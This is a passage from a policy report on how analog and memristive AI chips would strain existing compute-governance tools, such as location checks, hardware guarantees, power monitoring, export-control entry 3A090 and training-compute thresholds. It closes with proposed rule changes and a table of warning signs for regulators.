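where *c* is the speed of light. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and the mainland is further, so the chip cannot be in either place. Delays make a chip seem further away, never closer. A smuggler therefore gains nothing by slowing the reply, although a chip on a slow network may fail the test while sitting exactly where it should be. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

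Pings are also cheap. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports that the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

Checking a chip's location by ping requires a network connection, firmware that responds to the ping and secure storage for a cryptographic key. It does not depend on how the chip multiplies. The H100 already has the necessary security features, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers software-only location verification feasible in the near future. An analog accelerator could have the same features in its digital circuitry.

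However, an analog die sold on its own would have no such part. Even in a finished package, a key on the digital die identifies only that die, so a company that obtained spare analog dies could pair them with digital dies that don't respond to pings.

Using pings to check a chip's location also relies on the chip having a fixed address, as a GPU in a data centre does. But the EN100 goes into laptops, and Honda wants analog chips in cars. A regulator could at most check which country these chips are in, and would get many false alarms when people travel abroad with them.

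Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key and use it to answer from another machine. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences instead, and its method re-identified up to 100% of the GPUs in small tests. Analog chips should suit this method well, since no two arrays have exactly the same errors. But their cells drift over time and also change whenever someone loads a new model, so a fingerprint would need to rely on more stable parts, such as the converters.

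### American law and Nvidia's own tool

No American law yet requires location checks, but the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require them for exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists it among three chip-security bills that could be added to the Senate's annual defence bill. By October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

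The March 2026 committee text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The department could choose pings, periodic audits or other methods. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The bill also has a clause against reading it as requiring kill switches or geofencing (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *The Chip Security Act*).

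The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

For analog chips, the bill's definition of a covered product matters more than its technology. The version introduced in 2025 covers chips and computers listed under 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, so a company could export EN100s for laptops without any location check.

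On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

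Nvidia can impose such a condition because its customers have few alternatives. An analog start-up looking for its first large order would have much less leverage, and a Chinese start-up would have no reason to impose the condition.

### Usage reports and limits inside the chip

A location check doesn't show what the chip is doing. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, and a regulator could ask for the readings. But Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D, partly because these counters are meant for debugging and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware.

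An analog chip's digital controller could estimate how much computation the chip does by counting how often it reads each array and multiplying by the number of cells. This overestimates the computation if a layer fills only part of an array, or if the chip feeds in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time and needs eight reads for one multiplication. Each design would therefore need its own rule for converting reads into operations.

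Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal. A separate "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, monitors the instructions and data that go in and out, and can disable the chip if someone breaks in. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out what countries would need before they could rely on such devices:

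- a design that rival governments trust, perhaps because they developed it together
- inspectors and cameras at the factories, and independent tests of every guarantee processor
- a registry of fabs, relevant chips and data centres
- an agreed definition of which chips are powerful enough to matter.

They also suggest sending about one in a thousand finished devices to a laboratory for detailed examination. If a proportion *p* of devices is examined, the chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one device in a thousand examined and 1,000 compromised, the chance is 63%.

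Analog chips make this scheme more expensive because each one does less computation. If the guarantee hardware costs $500 per device, it adds 2% to the price of an H100. Matching the H100's peak speed takes about ten EN100s, which would need $5,000 of guarantee hardware. A manufacturer could put many chips in one enclosure, but then a single break-in would expose all of them.

The guarantee processor would also have fewer chances to check which model a memristive chip is running. A GPU fetches its weights from memory repeatedly, so the processor can check the model many times. A memristive chip loads its weights once. The processor could record the model then, but it would not detect any changes the chip later made to its own weights.

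Petrie has also proposed an off-switch made of thousands of small security blocks. Each block disables a piece of essential logic unless it regularly receives a cryptographic licence. A block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. On an analog chip with a billion transistors, they would use 40%, so the designer would have to use far fewer blocks.

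Limits on high-speed links would do the least to control analog chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes how such limits could stop exported chips from working together on a frontier training run. One proposal that Ansari cites would limit communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. But analog chips that hold an 8-billion-parameter model pass only about 4 kilobytes per token from layer to layer, so a link at that limit could carry almost 250,000 tokens per second. The limits are becoming less effective against digital training too, since start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

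### Inspecting chips that keep their weights

An inspector can count analog cards as easily as GPUs, so physical inspection works about as well for either. Whether the inspection is unannounced matters much more. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 AI chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Inspectors could learn more from some analog chips than from GPUs. If an operator cut the power when inspectors arrived, a GPU's working memory would soon lose its contents, but a model stored in flash or memristive cells would remain. Some chips check and correct each cell as they program it, so they already have circuits for reading the cells. With the maker's help, an inspector could use these circuits to copy the weights and compare them with the models the operator had declared.

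This would not work on charge-domain chips like EnCharge's, whose SRAM cells also need power to retain data. An operator with enough warning could overwrite memristive cells too, and this can be quick because the new values do not have to be accurate.

Weights that stay in the chip are also easier to steal. A digital system can encrypt its stored weights and destroy the key if someone tampers with the system. In a crossbar, each cell's conductance is the weight, so ordinary encryption would ruin the calculation. A flexHEG enclosure that detected a break-in would have to overwrite every cell, and would need its own power supply to do so.

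Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might extract a powerful model by compromising just one device. Small analog chips reduce that risk because each would hold only a piece of the model. An MLX300 could store less than 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model, so an attacker would need nearly all of the 125 chips.

### Rerunning a computation to check it

Inspectors may also want proof of how a developer trained a model. In proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records the data used between saves. A verifier then reruns a few training segments and checks that the weights change as recorded. In a related proposal, firmware on each chip saves a hash of the weights, a short code that changes completely if any digit in the weights changes. Ansari rates these methods as requiring R&D even for GPUs, which, like analog chips, do not always repeat a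 calculation exactly.

Analog noise makes an exact match practically impossible. Suppose an output should be 7, but individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 225 readings reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a discrepancy of 0.1. But averaging removes only read noise, not programming error, so a verifier with another copy of the hardware would get a different average.

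Small differences would also grow from layer to layer and from one training step to the next. The verifier could avoid this by checking each layer separately, starting from the previous layer's recorded converter output. For a model with 32 layers that each pass on 4,096 8-bit numbers, the record takes about 131 kilobytes per token, which is manageable for a sample. If a hybrid calculates its weight updates digitally, the verifier could recheck them much as on a GPU.

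The remaining difficulty is deciding how much error to accept. If the verifier accepts errors of 5% in each weight, the check would still expose a completely different model, but it could easily miss a lightly fine-tuned version of the declared one. Light fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, so a developer could do this and still pass the check.

### Power, heat and buildings

An inspector first has to know that a data centre exists. Large training runs draw a lot of power at a steady rate, and Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection. Almost all the power leaves the building as heat, which infrared cameras can detect from a distance.

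Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s use 25 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt cluster has about 80,000, not counting cooling. The table shows how much power the same work would take on chips 4 and 20 times as efficient. Four is close to the simulated saving for a complete analog accelerator, and 20 is the top of EnCharge's advertised range. The last column assumes, for illustration, that inspectors overlook any site below 10 megawatts.

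| Hardware | Power for the same work | Equivalent number of average American homes | Largest cluster below 10 MW, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPUs | 100 MW | 83,000 | 8,000 |
| Chips 4 times as efficient | 25 MW | 21,000 | 32,000 |
| Chips 20 times as efficient | 5 MW | 4,200 | 160,000 |

A 25-megawatt site would be hard to hide because it still needs a large grid connection and cooling plant. A 5-megawatt site could fit in an existing factory and look like many other industrial electricity customers. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often relying on it leads to false alarms. There are many more 5-megawatt sites than 100-megawatt ones, so inspectors would have to rule out far more buildings.

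The chips would be harder to hide than their power use. Matching the peak speed of 80,000 H100s would take about 790,000 EN100 cards, which is more than the number of GPUs that smugglers are thought to have taken to China in two years. Those cards would draw up to 6.5 megawatts. If the cluster mainly generated text for individual users, memory speed would be the limit, and the operator would need about 3.9 million cards and 32 megawatts.

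A cooperative data centre operator can supply other signals. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network traffic, processor use and memory traffic. A chip that keeps its weights in place produces little memory traffic, so these classifiers would need retraining on examples from such chips.

Whether developers would use the energy saving for more computing depends on whether money or power limits them. Electricity costs so much less than the chips that a fourfold gain in efficiency would, over four years, save only enough to buy 12% more chips at the same price. But a developer that has money and cannot get a larger grid connection would probably use the full 100 megawatts again. If its computing grew 2.5-fold a year, like the world's new supply, it would use up a fourfold gain in about 18 months and a twentyfold gain in a little over three years.

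A developer trying to avoid detection would keep its power use below the level inspectors notice and use the more efficient chips to do more work within that limit. Power monitoring would therefore still reveal most large commercial data centres, but it would become less reliable for detecting the operators that inspectors most want to find.

For now, such a hidden site could only run models, because analog chips cannot train frontier ones. Frontier training would stay on digital chips and draw as much power as before. Smaller training runs are already hard to detect from their power use. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

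### Ansari's 20 mechanisms on analog hardware

The table sorts the mechanisms by how well they would work on analog chips. Where Ansari gives two ratings, the first is for the simpler version.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | On analog chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Deployable | Carries over |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Carries over |
| Cloud providers refusing service | Deployable | Carries over |
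| Physical inspection | Deployable | Carries over |
| Location tracking | Near-term / R&D | Carries over if the chip has a security module and a fixed address |
| Compute licensing | Deployable / R&D | Reporting carries over if developers count operations from the model |
| Workload classification | Deployable / near-term | Needs new training examples |
| Chip registry and trade data | Deployable / near-term | Needs a new rule for which chips to include |
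| Export controls | Deployable | Need a new performance formula |
| On-chip metering | R&D | Needs a conversion rule for each design |
| Attestation of workloads by secure hardware | R&D | Needs a secure link between digital and analog parts |
| Proof-of-training | R&D | Needs approximate checks instead of exact ones |
| FlexHEG claims | R&D | Need cheaper enclosures and a way to erase stored weights |
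| Remote attestation through licences | Near-term / R&D | Needs a security module |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | Needs a security module |
| Hardware off-switches | R&D | Need a smaller design |
| Remote disablement | R&D / politically speculative | Needs a security module |
| Power monitoring | Deployable / near-term | Fails for small, efficient sites |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term / speculative | Fail for inference |
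| Controls on chipmaking supplies | Deployable / near-term | Fail at mature nodes under current rules |

The tools that would also work for analog chips mostly apply to companies and buildings, while those that need a redesign are mostly built into the chip. Few of these on-chip tools are ready even for GPUs. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers started in 2027, the mechanisms would be common between 2032 and 2035, about when analog chips could first reach 1% of new data-centre computing power. Designers therefore still have time to plan for analog hardware, which would be much easier than adding security modules to chips already in use.

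## Rewriting the rules and choosing warning signs

Lawmakers and regulators also have time to adapt their rules, and the export controls are the easiest to change first. BIS can amend entry 3A090 in a final rule, without an act of Congress or public comment. It could name analog chips in the entry again, or control chips based on how fast they run a real model. Legislators could base duties on the developer or on tested capabilities instead of training compute. They could also add rules on cloud access, so that less depends on how BIS defines a chip.

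### Putting analog chips back into 3A090

The simplest amendment would restore the 2022 clause, which scored an analog chip by multiplying its TOPS by 8. That would settle whether an analog array counts and how many bits to assign to it. BIS, which wrote the clause, comes closest to advocating this change. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS's stated aim in 2023 was to cover weaker chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", which would include an analog chip that could do such training.

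BIS should not restore the whole 2022 entry, though. Take a hypothetical chip made with planar transistors that reaches 1,000 analog TOPS at 8 bits and keeps an 8-billion-parameter model in its cells, with no external DRAM. It scores 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, far above the limit of 4,800. But the 2022 entry covered only chips that also had links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. At full speed, this chip would process about 62,500 tokens per second. If each token required moving 8 kilobytes in and out, the chip would need only 0.5 gigabytes per second. Its designer could therefore use slower links and export it freely. According to CSET, Nvidia designed its chips for China around the link-speed limit before BIS removed it.

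A new clause should also state the analog limit directly in TOPS. The old limit was 600 TOPS, but *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) gives it as 38,400, which comes from multiplying 4,800 by 8 instead of dividing by 8.

The clause alone would leave the planar gap open. BIS could close it by counting the area of any die that contains analog arrays. Under that rule, a 28-nanometre chip with a score of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres would have a density of 6.7. This is above the 5.92 threshold in 3A090.a, so its maker would need a licence to sell it to Chinese data centres.

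Assuming 8 bits for every analog chip is crude, because it doubles the score of a chip with only 4 bits of real precision. That inaccuracy seems acceptable for a rule that an exporter can apply in five minutes.

### Measuring chips on a real model

Gupta and Reddie propose replacing peak speed with performance measured on the workloads that worry the government. They point to the WSE-2, a digital processor from the American company Cerebras that fills a whole wafer and has 40 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Link speed matters little for such a chip, as it does for an analog chip that stores its model. They suggest using MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, and want the Commerce Department to update the thresholds every two years and reconsider the metrics every five.

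For language models, the metric could be tokens per second on a reference model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations per token. A digital chip exactly at the 4,800 limit performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so at 40% of its peak it would process 15,000 tokens per second. Suppose BIS set the limit at that speed. The table shows how the hypothetical chip would fare under each version of the rules.

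| Rule | Result for the 1,000-TOPS chip | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Current 3A090, if the array counts | TPP of 8,000 | Yes |
| Current 3A090, if only digital units count | Small TPP from the digital units | No |
| 2022 entry, with ordinary links | Score of 8,000, but links too slow | No |
| 2022 analog clause without the link condition | Score of 8,000 | Yes |
| Workload test, if the chip reaches 40% of its peak | 25,000 tokens per second | Yes |
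| Workload test, if it reaches 20% | 12,500 tokens per second | No |

As the last two rows show, a workload test avoids the need to define an analog operation, and it gives a lower score to a chip that loses most of its speed to attention or data conversion. The test also works for photonic chips and later kinds of hardware.

But the result would depend heavily on the details of the test. BIS would have to set a minimum accuracy, or a maker could run the chip so fast that it produced nonsense. It would also have to choose how many users the chip serves at once, because a card like the EN100 compares much worse with a GPU when it generates text for one user. If the hypothetical chip held only 3 billion weights, it couldn't run the reference model alone, so the laboratory would need to test three chips together and divide the result by three.

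Software is a harder problem because a chip's score depends on its compiler. A maker could pass the test by using poor software, then release a better version after export. Foundries would also struggle to apply the test, because they have to decide whether to ship a chip before anyone has run a model on it.

Under the January 2026 licensing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), independent laboratories already test a representative sample of each batch of chips, and applicants report peak power as well as speed. Those laboratories could also run a reference model on the chips. However, only companies that apply for a licence go through this process. Gupta and Reddie's proposal to make benchmark entries a condition of a licence has the same weakness, since a maker who believes its chip is outside 3A090 won't apply. BIS would still need a simple score to decide which chips to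 test, so a workload test would work better as a supplement to a restored analog clause than as a replacement for one.

### Leaving cameras and hearing aids alone

A clause that covered chips by technology, such as "circuits that use memristors", would be a mistake, because the same cells are useful in tiny devices. At 25 TOPS per watt, a hearing aid with one milliwatt available for AI reaches 0.025 TOPS and scores 0.2, while a security camera with two watts available reaches 50 TOPS and scores 400. Both scores are far below 1,600, the lowest threshold in 3A090, so a restored clause would not affect these devices if BIS kept the current limits.

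Lowering the limits to make it harder for buyers to get around them by combining many small chips could backfire. *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024) explains that when controls cover only the most advanced products, a foreign rival has little reason to invest in catching up. Extending the controls to ordinary products gives the rival a much larger market, which pays for more research. The association also reports that some foreign customers avoid American parts even when no control applies, because they fear future controls.

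Its members have an obvious interest here, since China accounted for 35% of American chip sales in 2022. The argument still fits small analog chips well, because Chinese factories can make them and many customers want them. It is weaker for a 1,000-TOPS data-centre chip, which has no established market for American firms to lose.

Cars are a harder case. If the 100,000 TOPS that Honda and Mythic want in each vehicle came from a hundred of the hypothetical chips, each chip would score 8,000, too high for the exemption for products not meant for data centres. BIS could exempt chips installed in finished vehicles, but the exemption should exclude spare parts shipped in bulk. BIS would also have to check that nobody was buying cars for their processors.

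### Regulating developers and capabilities

Changing 3A090 would not fix training-compute thresholds. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Under its sample wording, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending on analog hardware counts the same as spending on GPUs, so nobody has to convert analog currents into a count of operations.

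Their case does not depend on analog chips. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Counting operations is also getting harder on digital machines. Legislators have to decide, for example, whether a failed training run counts, and whether a small model should count if a larger one discovered its architecture. Companies and their budgets change more slowly than training methods and are easier for a regulator to understand.

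By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compute thresholds are a light burden because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. It also suggests giving the latest chips only to developers who accept oversight. That incentive would weaken if developers could buy capable analog chips from many factories.

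Cheaper hardware would also cause problems for spending thresholds. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion a year, including $800 million on computing. If analog chips made computing ten times cheaper, the developer's total spending for the same work would fall to $780 million, and the law would no longer cover it. The developer might well spend the savings on more computing, but a small group with a very capable model could stay below the threshold permanently.

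Congress is considering a bill that combines a compute threshold with revenue and spending thresholds. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act sets basic duties for anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties begin at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the basic tier because the earlier draft, which used only revenue, would have missed a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell.

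The summary refers to "operations" without limiting them to integer or floating-point ones. If the bill does the same, a developer would find it harder to argue that analog sums don't count. But a developer still has to pass the compute threshold before the spending tests matter, and the responsible official could only raise the thresholds, not lower them. An either-or test, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as an option, would suit analog hardware better. A developer would be covered if it passed 10²⁶ operations or spent $1 billion, so its spending could qualify it even if its operation count were disputed.

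Tested capability is the most direct trigger, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the hardware that trained it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, while regulators have used compute as a proxy.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a law with this trigger would reward developers for not looking for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring new duties. They add that such capabilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Outside testers would reduce the first problem. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent organisations. A simple first test is still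 needed because evaluators can't examine every model. They can use spending or compute to choose where to start, and what happens next can depend on the capabilities they find.

If a developer moves a tested model to analog chips, the evaluators should repeat at least the safety tests, because analog noise can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Adding rules on cloud access and models

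Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes that governments combine chip controls with compute thresholds, limits on who can query advanced models and at what scale, and checks on who uses those models through the cloud. Someone who evades one restriction would still face the others.

The benefit of layering rules depends on whether the same workaround gets past all of them. If each of three rules independently stopped 70% of attempts, only 2.7% would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But a Chinese company that ran a freely downloadable model on Chinese-made analog chips would need no imported chip, foreign cloud or American model, so none of the three would affect it. Layering is therefore much better at restricting access to American services than at limiting what China can do at home.

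The cloud rules are incomplete. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws bind only model developers, whereas California's failed SB 1047 would also have bound companies that sell computing power. The federal rule on remote access applies only to chips that BIS already controls. A rule based on customers' spending would avoid that gap. It could, for example, require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone who spends more than $1 million a month on AI computing, whether the servers hold GPUs or crossbars.

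Rewriting the rules requires paperwork and diplomacy. Chatham House warns that customers will look for gaps between countries' rules if governments act separately, and that erratic American policy makes allies reluctant to depend on a shared system.

### Warning signs

Most of these fixes can wait until analog hardware nears large-scale use, if someone monitors its progress. The thresholds below are judgements, chosen to give regulators time to act.

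| Sign | Threshold | Rule it would put in doubt | Who could watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog training | A 1-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch, with most operations on physical analog arrays | Training-compute thresholds, especially audits that count from the hardware | Government AI evaluators, Epoch AI |
| A data-centre order | Analog chips with a combined 1.5 million TOPS at 8 bits | 3A090 and the remote-access rule | BIS, industry analysts |
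| A large model on one chip | 8 billion parameters without external DRAM, within two points of digital accuracy | Limits on memory bandwidth, and the transistor count that foundries use | BIS's technical advisers, test laboratories |
| Chinese production | 10,000 12-inch wafers a month of analog AI chips at 28 nm or above | Equipment controls aimed at advanced nodes | Yole Group, TrendForce |
| Energy use | 20 times as many tokens per joule as a current GPU, for a complete system with many users | Detection of data centres by their power use | Benchmark organisers, data-centre operators |

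A model with a billion parameters would be about eight times as large as the largest one trained in an analog simulation so far. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take only about 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of California's threshold, but the run would show that the method works on real chips. The data-centre figure equals 12 million TPP, the level at which BIS already restricts remote access to controlled chips. At 10,000 wafers a month, Chinese factories would need seven months to produce the 70,000 wafers required for 1,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

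These thresholds are low because laws take time to come into force. Most of the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect 18 months after it passed. If analog shipments grew tenfold a year, they would grow about 32-fold in that time, and orders at the data-centre threshold would grow to about 24,000 H100s' worth.

BIS could have its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee watch for the warning signs. In WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, a BIS official credits that committee with helping to define TPP, so it has the right expertise. Such committees include people from the chip industry, who hear about large orders early but may not want new controls on their products. Gupta and Reddie recommend a standing expert committee to help BIS judge licence applications, and academic members could balance industry interests on this committee too.

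Whoever keeps the list should count only working hardware that someone other than the maker has tested, or orders that a buyer has confirmed. TetraMem's and Anatrix's recent tape-outs would not qualify, and neither would Mythic's internal benchmarks. When a sign appears, BIS or the legislature should have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to amend the rule or publish its reasons for not changing it.
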